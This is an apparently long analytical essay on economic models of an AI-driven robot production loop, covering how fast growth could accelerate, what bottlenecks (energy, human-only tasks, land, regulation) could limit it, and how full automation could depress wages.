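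Binder intends the third row to cover the switch away from fossil fuels as well as poorer ore. Its figure of 0.70 at emergency rates looks generous, since his own estimates for an electrified economy are 0.45 to 0.50 before any lags. A loop that runs on solar power would therefore probably be slower than the lower rows suggest, unless solar equipment gets much cheaper.

The result does not depend heavily on American data. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables and assuming free labour. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. He had no suitable data for China, which has by far the largest manufacturing industry.

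### Getting there from today's economy

The von Neumann growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy has far too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool makers, so its first doubling would take longer.

A simple model illustrates the delay. Suppose that each year investors put a share f of today's annual output Y into a new sector that is run entirely by robots and reinvests everything it makes. If K is the sector's capital and g is its growth rate from reinvestment, then dK/dt = gK + fY. If the sector starts with no capital, then K = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1) after t years.

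Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the whole of the old economy. If κ is the capital needed per unit of annual output, that happens when K = κY. Setting the two expressions for K equal and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) · ln(1 + gκ/f).

The United States has about three dollars of capital for every dollar of annual output, so κ = 3, and it invests about 13% of its output in buildings, equipment and other physical capital, so f = 0.13. With g = 0.6, gκ/f is 13.8 and t is ln(14.8)/0.6, or 4.5 years. The next doubling of total output, from twice today's level to four times, takes another 1.75 years, because by then the robot sector is half of the economy.

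The share f has relatively little effect. If investors diverted only 0.1% of output instead of 13%, they would spend 130 times less money, and the first doubling would take about 12.5 years, eight years longer. The growth rate g matters more. With f at 13% and g at 0.3, close to the emergency rate after consumption, the first doubling takes 6.9 years.

Setting κ = 3 is cautious. A sector that grows by 60% a year out of its own production must make at least 60 cents' worth of goods a year for every dollar of capital, so its κ cannot exceed 1.67. With κ = 1.67, the first doubling would take 3.6 years.

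Binder also models the transition across 71 sectors of the economy, with an imaginary planner deciding at every moment which to expand. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because today's economy makes so little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries to grow, because it is already large and its plants need a lot of capital. Its output takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. Robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

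The four-year doubling time is fairly robust, partly because the errors offset each other. If plants ran day and night and new capital could start work immediately, the model's electricity output would double in 2.4 years, but an average construction lag of half a year raises that to about four. Diverting existing capital, such as office buildings, would hardly shorten the doubling time, since people are using most of that capital and little of it would be useful in a steelworks.

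Two or three years after full automation, people might see high prices and a lot of building sites, but not yet great abundance. Binder expects investors to bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive for a while. He thinks more people could end up working in factories during the boom.

### Could AI run the robots?

All of this depends on AI that can do physical work. Binder argues that such AI would follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Doing every remote job already requires spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, so a system with those skills could run a robot. He also thinks adequate hardware already exists. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees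 farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch.

These examples are good evidence that a competent mind can do skilled work with crude hands, but weaker evidence that it can do so quickly, because people used remote manipulators only where nobody could be present. Slowness matters less than it seems, though, because a robot that takes ten times as long as a person is equivalent to one that costs ten times as much, and the economy would still double in about two years or less. More robots can't make up for a job that no robot can do at all. Binder answers that the workers freed from all the other tasks could do the remaining ones for a good while.

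Computing costs are less certain than the tenfold test implies. Binder relies on an estimate that a thousand trillion calculations per second is enough to match a human brain, but plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. In a reply to readers, he conceded that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth substantially, but he expects the slowdown to be temporary because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

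Binder says that current systems are not close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. His tables cannot show when, or whether, that will change. Vasco Grilo made this point when he reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. Grilo thinks the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder would partly agree. He thinks economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. In his view, they may be right, but their claim is about technology.

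### Would factories keep working as they did in 2017?

The tables describe factories designed for people, at a time when wages were high and interest rates low. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how much faster growth could be if firms chose methods to suit cheap robots, without inventing anything. Binder is most confident about removing what only human workers need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments.

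Firms could also build equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold over the 30-year life of a durable machine, so for nearly all of that time the machine contributes a tiny share of total output. A cheaper machine that lasts a few years would be a better investment.

Older production methods become attractive too. According to Binder's historical tables, the von Neumann growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947. It fell despite great technical progress because much of that progress consisted of replacing workers with expensive machinery. A steelworks with fifty workers and simple equipment was uneconomical in 2017. If robots did the work for a small fraction of a human wage, it could again be more economical than a steelworks with five workers and far more equipment.

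For 97 goods comparable across the decades, Binder uses a computer to pick the cheapest method from five years. Combined with the other changes, this gives a central estimate of 1 to 2 a year for the growth rate, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The upper half of that range is shaky. The safest comparisons, between goods measured in physical units such as tonnes, give 1.12 a year once human facilities are removed. Rates well above that depend on comparing goods by their inflation-adjusted value, which is a poor guide to whether a machine from 1963 could do the job of one from 2017. Binder also did not recalculate the effects of depletion.

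Relying on solar power could cancel most of the gain. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates each industry's payback time, meaning how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself. In an economy run on today's solar panels, electricity's payback time would be 1.6 years, so growth could not exceed 1/1.6, or about 0.64 a year, even if everything else were free. The whole economy would grow at 0.48 a year, compared with 1.15 for the same economy on fossil fuels. The choice between coal and solar power therefore affects growth more than most of the improvements in the third part.

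Better solar equipment could remove that limit. Binder sketches a system of very thin panels, batteries and power lines designed to last one year instead of twenty-five. With power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the system would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. Once he counts the factories that make the panels and allows for delays, the energy supply could double in between ten days and a month. The system needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet produces at scale. These cells require iodine and caesium, and known reserves of both would run out after a few doublings of world power, although seawater contains plenty of iodine and a design without caesium should be possible. The doubling time is also a limit for the energy supply alone, and Binder notes that robots and chips have much longer supply chains, which are harder to analyse from first principles.

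### Chips, and who would buy the output

Some readers of the series thought that chip production would limit everything else, because the industry is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He added that he had not looked into it in detail and that his model might hide the problem inside a larger sector.

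The tables list 398 industries, but most of the capital data come from about 70 broader groups. A group can look easy to expand even when one machine inside it is very hard to make. An item that makes up a small share of the value can still have a large effect on growth, as the missing chips did for the robots with 99.9% closure. Extra spending helps only if it can shorten the delay, and an input-output table doesn't show whether it can. The calculation is more convincing for steel and concrete, which many firms know how to make, than for the most advanced chips.

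The other common objection is that factories produce things because somebody eventually wants them. Nobody needs a new car every other day, so the owners of an automated economy would have no reason to keep doubling it. This question doesn't arise in Binder's model, because the planner's goal is assumed to be growth.

Binder has two answers: unmet demand and rivalry between countries. Giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A country with a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year would have four times its rival's production, including of weapons, so neither could easily stop. If two equal countries could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would have about twice the output after two years.

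The first answer works for a limited time. Tenfold growth is a little over three doublings, which would take about five and a half years at 20 months each, once the economy had the right mix of industries. After that, demand would have to come from things that people do not consume today, or from states and companies that want to outgrow each other. Rivalry could sustain growth for much longer, but that is a prediction about politics, and even countries with rivals do not currently invest everything they can in heavy industry. If robots can do the work, the production data support a few fast doublings much better than a long run of them.

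## Whether growth would accelerate, and what could hold it back

A few fast doublings would transform industry, but they would lead to a singularity only if each took less time than the one before. Let K be the stock of robots, factories and other capital, and let each unit add g units a year, so that dK/dt = gK. The doubling time shrinks only if g rises. With fixed technology, g is constant and no higher than the von Neumann growth rate, so K grows exponentially but stays finite.

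### How learning could produce a finite date

Manufacturers usually get better at making things the more they make. If robots and factories became cheaper in this way, each unit of capital could produce more new capital, and g would rise with K. A simple way to write this is g = g₀(K/K₀)^a, where K₀ is the starting stock, g₀ is the starting growth rate and a measures how strongly experience raises it. With x standing for K/K₀, the growth equation becomes dx/dt = g₀x^(1+a), and its solution is

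x = (1 − a·g₀·t)^(−1/a).

This becomes infinite at t = 1/(a·g₀), so even a tiny positive a gives a finite, though distant, date. Growth is exponential only if a is zero. If a is negative, because poorer ores raise costs more than experience lowers them, growth is slower than exponential.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 1.5 years, and the three after that take nine months. Infinitely many doublings fit into 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... = 6 years. This corresponds to a = 1/3 in the equation, because K has to grow eightfold for g to double. Costs in the equation fall smoothly instead of in steps, so K reaches infinity sooner, after 4.8 years.

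An experience curve shows how much costs fall as production grows. Forethought found no trustworthy curve for robots, so it collected curves for other industries. The last column below shows the results of the stepwise calculation for those curves, again assuming that the first doubling takes one year.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Years until output would be infinite |
|---|---|---|
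| Chemicals | 1–10 | 2–20 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 2–5 |
| Energy | 2–10 | 4–20 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 4–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 4–20 |
| Whole economy | 3 | 6 |
| Robots (an investment firm's figure, without its data) | 1 | 2 |

Forethought concludes that robot numbers would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled, which puts the date when the number of robots would become infinite two to ten years away. Its list also includes Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, where a fifth of a doubling halved the cost. With that figure in the smooth equation, the number of robots would become infinite 12 days after its first doubling, so the figure is unsuitable for steelworks.

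The other figures, for agriculture, chips and the whole economy, come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023; final version 2026), a review of growth models, uses the same estimates as measures of research effort, not production. The six-year example therefore assumes that research effort doubles whenever the stock of robots does. That could happen if AI did the research and the loop also made the chips.

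Cheaper robots alone would raise g only slightly, because robot manufacturing is a tiny part of Binder's automated economy. Construction, metals and power stations would have to get cheaper too. The energy industries have low learning rates compared with the others in this table, so the slower end of Forethought's range seems more plausible than the faster end.

### Where the acceleration would stop

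In the six-year example, the stock has doubled nine times after 5.25 years, reaching 512 times its starting size, and the doubling time has fallen to six and a half weeks. That is close to the doubling time for rats in Forethought's comparison with animals. After 21 doublings, the doubling time is less than three days, similar to that of fruit flies. Beyond that point, the equation describes machines that can rebuild a whole industrial economy and also reproduce faster than almost any animal.

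Forethought expects doubling times of less than a day before the Earth runs out of room for robots. But its ceiling on robot numbers allows only for the energy robots use, not for the energy that steelworks and mines need. Trammell and Korinek put humanity's energy use at less than 1/5,000 of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. Capturing 5% of that sunlight, the share Forethought assumes, would allow energy use to grow at least 250-fold, or about eight doublings. In the example, the eighth doubling takes three months and ends after five years. So unless production came to need much less energy, or could use sources other than sunlight on Earth, an accelerating loop would hit the energy limit before it could double as fast as a rat population does.

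The equation also ignores the time it takes to build each factory. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) proves that a feedback loop with separate rounds can reach infinity only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. He gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of the chips they run on. The first doubling takes two years and the next takes one, because the researchers now think twice as fast. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... adds up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, there is no singularity, however much each round adds.

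Ord thinks it very unlikely that, when AI improves AI, the rounds of improvement could become arbitrarily short. Arbitrarily short rounds are even less likely for factories, since concrete has to set and machines have to travel to the site. Growth could still accelerate for a time. If it were 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, the total would overtake any exponential but stay finite at every date. Ord expects growth in an AI explosion to speed up as the rounds get shorter, settle into a fast exponential once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off. A robot production loop would probably follow the same course, with a slower middle phase.

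### What growth models require

In the equations so far, machines do all the work from the start. Economists' growth models begin with people doing much of it, so growth depends heavily on how well machines can replace workers, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Enough machines can make up for any shortage of workers if the elasticity is above one, but if it is below one, the number of workers limits output however many machines there are. Trammell and Korinek report that the elasticity between capital and labour today is no higher than one.

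In their account, growth takes off once AI raises that elasticity above one. In the simplest case, machines are perfect substitutes for people, and output is Y = AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, A is the number of machines each can build in a year, L is labour, and B is labour's productivity. If A is fixed, growth is exponential. If A rises, the robots might double in number one year and triple the next. For robot production to reinforce itself, the elasticity only has to exceed one in the industries that make capital goods. Robots could multiply quickly even if restaurants and nurseries still needed people, although consumption might then grow slowly.

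In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a similar condition from a different starting point. They treat computers and robots as programmable hardware, and argue that growth would follow the accumulation of that hardware once human thinking was no longer essential to production, even if machines were not perfect substitutes for it. They put the resulting growth at 20–30% a year, the historical pace of Moore's law. Their rate is lower than Binder's because they base it on past progress in chips, while he bases his on how much equipment factories can make.

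An earlier model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* by Hanson (2001), shows how sudden the change could be. In the model, computer prices halve every two years, but machines that could replace people at first cost too much to be worth building. Once they become worthwhile, growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Growth then stays at 45% because Hanson assumes that computer prices fall at a constant rate.

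When he instead made technology improve with production experience, the model became extremely sensitive to labour's share. Lowering that share from 25% to 24.1% cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and lowering it to 24% made growth accelerate without end. It seems unlikely that a tenth of a percentage point would matter so much in the world economy, so the example is better evidence that learning can cause runaway growth in a model than that the real economy is close to it.

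Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of explosive growth. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. This happens if production is fully automated and technology keeps improving at a steady rate. In Type II, output becomes infinite in finite time, which happens if research is fully automated and existing ideas make new ones easier to find. They also show that a singularity is possible without complete automation.

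Ideas have been getting harder to find, however. Bloom estimates that research effort has to double about three times for technology to double once. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, at this rate, automating research alone would not sustain even exponential growth with a constant population. Robots that make robots, by contrast, already multiply exponentially with fixed technology, so any net gain from learning is enough to make that growth accelerate. A robot production loop is therefore a more dependable route to accelerating growth than automated research alone, although it would probably start later.

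**Growth over ten thousand years.** Davidson had earlier examined explosive growth in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), setting the threshold at 30% a year for the world economy. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. In the theory he finds most plausible, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and growth in the leading economies settled at about 2% per person.

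Machines that replace workers would restore the loop, because more output would again mean more workers. Davidson's condition for explosive growth is increasing returns to the inputs that output can be used to increase, so doubling both capital and technology must more than double production. A curve fitted to the historical data reaches infinity by 2047, but the output figures for dates as early as 5000 BC are estimates, and the trend fits the last 150 years poorly. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, also find it plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but consider high confidence unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks.

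Most of these models take the spread of automation as given. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) derives it from the data that work produces, since each time someone performs a task, the record helps train machines to do it. In the model, the last tasks take a very long time to automate if the stock of capital is fixed, but if capital can accumulate, output becomes infinite in finite time, even when every task is essential and extra data brings steeply diminishing returns. This result requires that enough data can eventually make a machine good at any task, which critics of explosive growth doubt.

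### Tasks that stay human

Suppose machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and useless at the other 5%. If every task is essential, output would still be limited by how much of the remaining 5% people can do, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which they get better at it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He calls such tasks weak links and argues that the vast majority of them must be automated before growth accelerates.

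Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, explains why rapid progress in some activities doesn't stop slower ones from holding back growth. When machines make something cheaply, its price falls, and people often spend a smaller share of their income on it even though they buy more. They spend a larger share on whatever still takes human hours, such as nursing, so overall growth depends more and more on the activities that improve most slowly. Agriculture, for example, has become vastly more productive, but it now makes up too little of a rich economy to raise overall growth much.

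Assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that output would rise by less than a fifth if machines became infinitely productive at the cognitive work that now earns a third of national income. They also assume that displaced office workers stay idle, whereas Forethought expects them to move into manual jobs.

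The maximum gain from automation depends on whether workers move to the tasks that stay human. If h is the share of tasks that stay human and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a maximum gain of (1/h)^(σ/(1−σ)), assuming the amount of human work on each remaining task stays the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains a similar formula for research, but it assumes everyone moves to the remaining tasks, which changes the exponent to 1/(1−σ). The table applies both formulas to production with h = 5%, starting from an economy in which people do every task.

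| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Workers stay where they are | Workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing can replace a missing task) | no gain | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Hanson was much less concerned about human-only work because he assumed an elasticity of one, as in the last row. When he reserved a 5% share for people, the economy's doubling time rose only from 18 months to 27.

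The limit on output also depends on what the 5% is a share of. If it means 5% of the hours people work today, the same workforce could support 20 times the output even with no substitution. If it means 5% of all tasks, including those machines already do, the limit is lower. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81% of tasks in 2023, so if the human share fell from 19% to 5%, people could spend only about four times as many hours on each remaining task.

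Binder accepts the ceiling but doubts that it would matter. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then someone would probably have automated the last tasks. That is a little over four doublings. Over ten years, it would mean growth of 35% a year, which is explosive even by Davidson's standard. Such a bottleneck therefore rules out a singularity but not an industrial explosion. This holds only if displaced workers can learn the remaining jobs. If those jobs required rare skills, the shortage would begin much earlier.

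His other reply is that many weak links lie outside the loop. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks likely to stay human for decades include helping a confused patient through the night, teaching kindergarten, playing professional sport, and rewiring a renovated building. Only the last has much to do with making robots. A shortage of kindergarten teachers would slow the growth of national income, but it would not stop steelworks from doubling. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since Jones and Tonetti model the whole economy and Binder counts physical production.

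**Physical work.** The bottleneck argument is strongest where the remaining tasks are physical and part of the loop. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) builds on the observation that reasoning is easier for machines than moving and handling things. In its example, AI could take over cognitive work after 11.5 years but physical work only after 92. This assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computing and that computing capacity grows by 22% a year. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, the 92 years would shrink to 22. Bara also considers a case in which some essential physical task is impossible to automate. That would prevent the loop from ever closing, but he assumes such a task exists and does not identify one.

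**Checking the machines' work.** *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human oversight is the last bottleneck, and that even if AI did 99% of the work, the 1% spent on essential checks could hold back a singularity. If that means 1% of today's hours, there is still room for the hundredfold growth described earlier. People might keep this bottleneck on purpose, because removing it would mean running an industry that nobody checks.

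### What happens when the last tasks go

Jones and Tonetti also model how quickly the weak links might disappear, in a preliminary paper whose numbers may change. In one version, automation continues at the pace typical of American business, and annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in this version becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

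Their condition for an explosion is that Φ, a measure of increasing returns, exceeds one. Φ is 0.95 in the first version and 2.06 in the second. As a rough check, they use the same equation as the learning example, with a = Φ − 1. For the second version, with a starting growth rate of 4.2%, the time to explosion is 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years. The full model takes almost 40 years, and they attribute the delay to weak links.

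A model designed to show how bottlenecks restrain growth can still produce a singularity within a few decades. The dispute is largely about how fast automation spreads and whether it ever reaches the last tasks. Bayesian Investor's July 2026 blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* describes the fastest scenario as reaching 13% growth by 2040, and argues that the figure should be at least 30% because automation will come sooner.

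The paper's historical estimates are less secure than its theory. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950. But their record of which tasks machines took over, and when, comes from asking ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. When they halve the rate of automation that ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

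### Land, regulation and refusal

Land and minerals are limited even if labour is not. If nothing could replace them, they would eventually stop growth. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely to happen soon, because natural resources earn less than 5% of income and their share is not clearly rising. They prefer to assume an elasticity of substitution of one, which means extra machines can partly make up for scarce land.

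In that case, a land share of 5% would slow growth only mildly, since a thousandfold increase in machines would reduce output per machine by about 29%. In the learning equation, land would lower a from 0.33 to 0.28, which would delay the singularity without preventing it. If technology improved at a fixed rate instead of through experience, land would prevent a singularity, and growth would settle at 20 times that rate, so technical progress of 1% a year would give growth of 20%. These results depend on the resource share staying small, and a shortage of something essential could raise it quickly.

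Energy supply could slow growth well before the Earth runs short of sunlight. Growiec and Prettner mention weak electricity grids and the difficulty of cooling computers, then assume that enough investment would overcome both. That assumption is reasonable over decades, but if extending the grid takes five years, it can't keep up with an economy that doubles every year.

Governments could also slow the loop or forbid it. Binder expects regulation to cause delays but thinks a permanent ban would be very hard to maintain. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to another, and if the United States banned them, China could end up with a far larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed on a ban, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the temptation to do so would grow with the potential gains.

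This is a good argument against a permanent ban, but a weaker one against a long delay. Mines, power stations and thousands of factories are hard to hide. A small country that allowed robots would still need chips and machine tools from abroad, so the few countries that make them could hold it back. Governments might also have stronger reasons to refuse than Binder allows. Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner acting for all of humanity might prefer to give up AI that could replace all human work if the risk of it causing human extinction could not be eliminated.

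### Looking for early signs

If capital were starting to replace labour on a large scale, economic statistics might show it before growth exploded. The owners of capital would receive a rising share of income, and productivity would grow faster. The economist William Nordhaus applied tests of this kind to American data in his 2021 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* and concluded that a singularity was not near.

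In Jones and Tonetti's newer data for American business, capital's share of income was 33% in both 1975 and 2000 but 42% in 2023. A singularity would require a rising capital share, though the share can rise for many other reasons. Davidson, writing in the same year as Nordhaus, saw no sign of faster growth in the leading economies, and if anything a slowdown.

Tests like these can show that an explosion has not begun, but they give little warning of one. In Jones and Tonetti's slower version, the paths with and without full automation look the same for 75 years. In their faster version, growth can explode while capital's share stays at about 37%, so a steady share would not be reassuring. A robot production loop would be even harder to detect in advance, because its growth depends on machines taking over the last essential human tasks, and national accounts do not record how close machines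 are to doing so.

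## What economic models say would happen to wages and professions

If a robot can do a job as well as a person, no employer has a reason to pay the person more than the robot costs. The cost of robots therefore puts a ceiling on pay for that job. Consider a $30,000 robot that works all 8,760 hours of the year, loses 20% of its value each year and uses $0.10 of electricity an hour. Its owner must also earn what the $30,000 could have earned elsewhere. If P is the robot's price, r the rate of return, d the rate of depreciation, H the hours worked in a year and e the hourly cost of power, then

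hourly cost = P(r + d)/H + e.

At 5% interest, this comes to $30,000 × 0.25/8,760 + $0.10, or about $1 an hour. In a fast-growing robot production loop, investors could earn much more elsewhere. At a return of 79% a year, the growth rate Binder calculated for factories running at emergency rates, the robot would cost about $3.50 an hour. A person who did the same work for 2,000 hours a year could earn at most about $2,000 at the 5% rate and $7,000 at the 79% rate.

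These figures leave out the cost of the computing that controls the robot. If Binder's $425,000 server, which replaces about 130 workers, also lost 20% of its value each year, computing would add roughly $0.40 an hour at 5% interest and $1.50 at 79%. If computing cost a thousand times as much, a robot would cost hundreds of dollars an hour and employers would keep hiring people.

The ceiling on wages would also take time to fall. The first robots would be scarce, so their owners could charge nearly as much as a human worker earns. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model this adjustment for computing power. At first, people and machines share a newly automated task, and the wage falls as investors add machines. Once machines do all of that task, people have moved to other tasks and additional machines raise their wages, but under full automation there are no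 other tasks to move to.

A dollar might also buy more, because robots would make many goods cheaper. Whether people could live on $1 an hour would depend on the prices of things robots could not make cheaper, such as land.

### What comparative advantage does and doesn't guarantee

People could still find work even if robots were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a robot can assemble ten parts or clean five rooms, while a person can assemble one part or clean two rooms. In the time it takes to clean one room, a robot could have assembled two parts, but a person could have assembled only half a part. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cleaning, and total output is highest if people clean.

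If robots also clean some of the rooms, a room is worth a fifth of a robot's hour, so a person who cleans two rooms an hour earns two-fifths of what a robot earns. With robots at $1 an hour, that is $0.40. Comparative advantage has quadrupled the person's pay from the $0.10 an hour that assembly would have brought in, but $0.40 is still not a living wage. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) makes the general point that when one trading partner is very large, as machines would be, it produces both goods and its costs set their relative prices.

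Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages can be too low to buy food even when workers have a comparative advantage. As long as machines cannot replace workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers would starve and the survivors would become scarce enough to earn more. If machines could replace them, wages could stay as low as the cost of keeping a machine running, which could be far less than the cost of feeding a person.

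### Why full automation could lower wages after earlier automation raised them

The most optimistic result comes from *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019), which shows that new technology raises average wages if investment goods, such as machines, become cheaper relative to consumer goods. The working-paper version adds the condition that competition must not weaken. Some groups of workers may still lose, although everyone can gain if workers can freely choose their occupation.

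The core of this argument is older. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) presents a simpler proof that Herbert Simon published in 1965. Suppose that making one unit of output takes a hours of work and uses up b units of capital. If w is the wage, measured in units of output, and r is the interest rate, competition ensures that costs equal the value of the output:

wa + (1 + r)b = 1.

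Firms adopt a new method only if it is cheaper at current wages and interest rates. If interest rates stay the same, wages have to rise until costs return to their previous level, so workers receive the whole gain even if the new method uses much less labour.

The table applies the equation to three methods with made-up numbers. Each method is cheaper than the one before it at the wages and interest rate of the time.

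| Method | Hours per unit (a) | Capital per unit (b) | Interest rate | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0.10 | 0.5 | 5% | 4.75 units |
| Labour-saving | 0.05 | 0.6 | 5% | 7.40 units |
| Robots only | 0 | 0.7 | 43% | 2.86 units |

The second method halves the labour in each unit and raises the wage by more than half. The third uses no labour, so the equation becomes (1 + r)b = 1, and technology alone fixes the interest rate at 43%. If capital still cost 5%, each unit would cost 0.735 to make and sell for 1, so investors would bid for capital to build more robots until the rate rose to 43%. People could still use the traditional method, but after paying 43% interest on their equipment they would earn 2.86 units an hour.

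Simon saw this exception, writing that technology could lower real wages only by making capital scarce and sharply raising interest rates. A robot production loop that doubles every year would do that, because nobody would lend to a human workshop at 5% if robots returned 79%. The optimistic result is therefore a good guide to partial automation but not to a loop that needs no workers, and it can fail even before full automation. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021) show that part of the gain from automation goes to capital owners. Moll explained in a comment on the Digitopoly post that they overturn the wage result by assuming that capital supply is less than perfectly elastic, meaning that more capital becomes available only at a higher return.

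In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise and then collapse as machines take over tasks that need more and more computing. Automation raises wages at first because it makes the economy more productive. Eventually there are too few machines for all the tasks they can do, and too few human-only tasks to employ everyone. Some people then do tasks that machines can also do, and are paid what a machine would cost for the same work. Since workers are interchangeable in the model, everyone's pay falls to that level.

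Wages can collapse while many tasks still need people. If capital stayed at the model's initial level, wages would reach their lowest point once machines could do 82% of tasks. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. With the paper's starting values, the wage falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, the return on capital after depreciation rises from about 6% to 40%, and output grows by 18% a year.

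If some tasks are always too complex for machines, the effect on wages depends on how fast automation proceeds. With the same parameter values, wages grow fastest when machines take over about 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. Above 18% a year, investors cannot build machines quickly enough to keep human labour scarce, and wages collapse even though machines still cannot do every task. A sudden burst of automation can also cause a temporary collapse. In one simulation, wages begin to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital.

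Wages could recover from the collapse even under full automation, because they would then rise in step with general productivity. They would take about 52 years to climb from 0.5 back to 1.4 if productivity grew by 2% a year, or about 11 years if it grew by 10%. Korinek and Suh show that automated research could make wages grow explosively, though they expect fixed resources to limit this growth at some point.

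Restrepo expects the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, to approach zero, but he argues that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. In his model, a person earns the value of the computing needed to replace them. That value stops growing while the quantity of computing continues to grow, so wages shrink towards zero as a fraction of income.

In his proof, he imagines a zone where some workers carry on as though AGI had never arrived and can produce as much as before. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them into it would raise total output, which is impossible if the economy is already efficient. So they must earn at least as much as before.

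This works only if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real zone would need tractors, buildings and land, and would have to outbid the robot economy for them. In the table of methods, its workers would earn 2.86 units an hour instead of the 4.75 they used to earn. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails when other resources are finite, but thinks the potential harm is limited because AGI would also expand the supply of land and energy. His starting economy has no computers or other capital, so his result guarantees only what people could earn without them. That is compatible with Korinek and Suh's model, where wages collapse to exactly what people could produce without machines.

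Farboodi and colleagues reach a result in between. In their model, wages rise and then stagnate as the economy approaches full automation, because workers generate the data that trains their replacements. If automation remains incomplete, wages can rise without limit. They also find that workers can be worse off when the economy can't easily do without their tasks. People then do more of those tasks, which produces more training data and speeds up their automation.

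### Scarce land and the assumption behind the dispute

Barnett's long-run argument doesn't depend on how quickly anyone builds machines. Let output be Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, where A is technology, L is combined human and machine labour, K is other capital, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. Suppose L and K both grow n-fold while land and technology stay the same. Each worker then has less land, so the wage is multiplied by n^(−c).

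If land's share of income were 10%, a thousandfold expansion would halve wages, and an expansion of about ten trillion times would cut them by 95%. Scarce land would therefore lower wages slowly if its share stayed that small, but much faster if nothing could replace land and its share rose. Barnett imagines machines bidding up the price of farmland, which could hold computers instead, until a person could no longer earn enough to eat.

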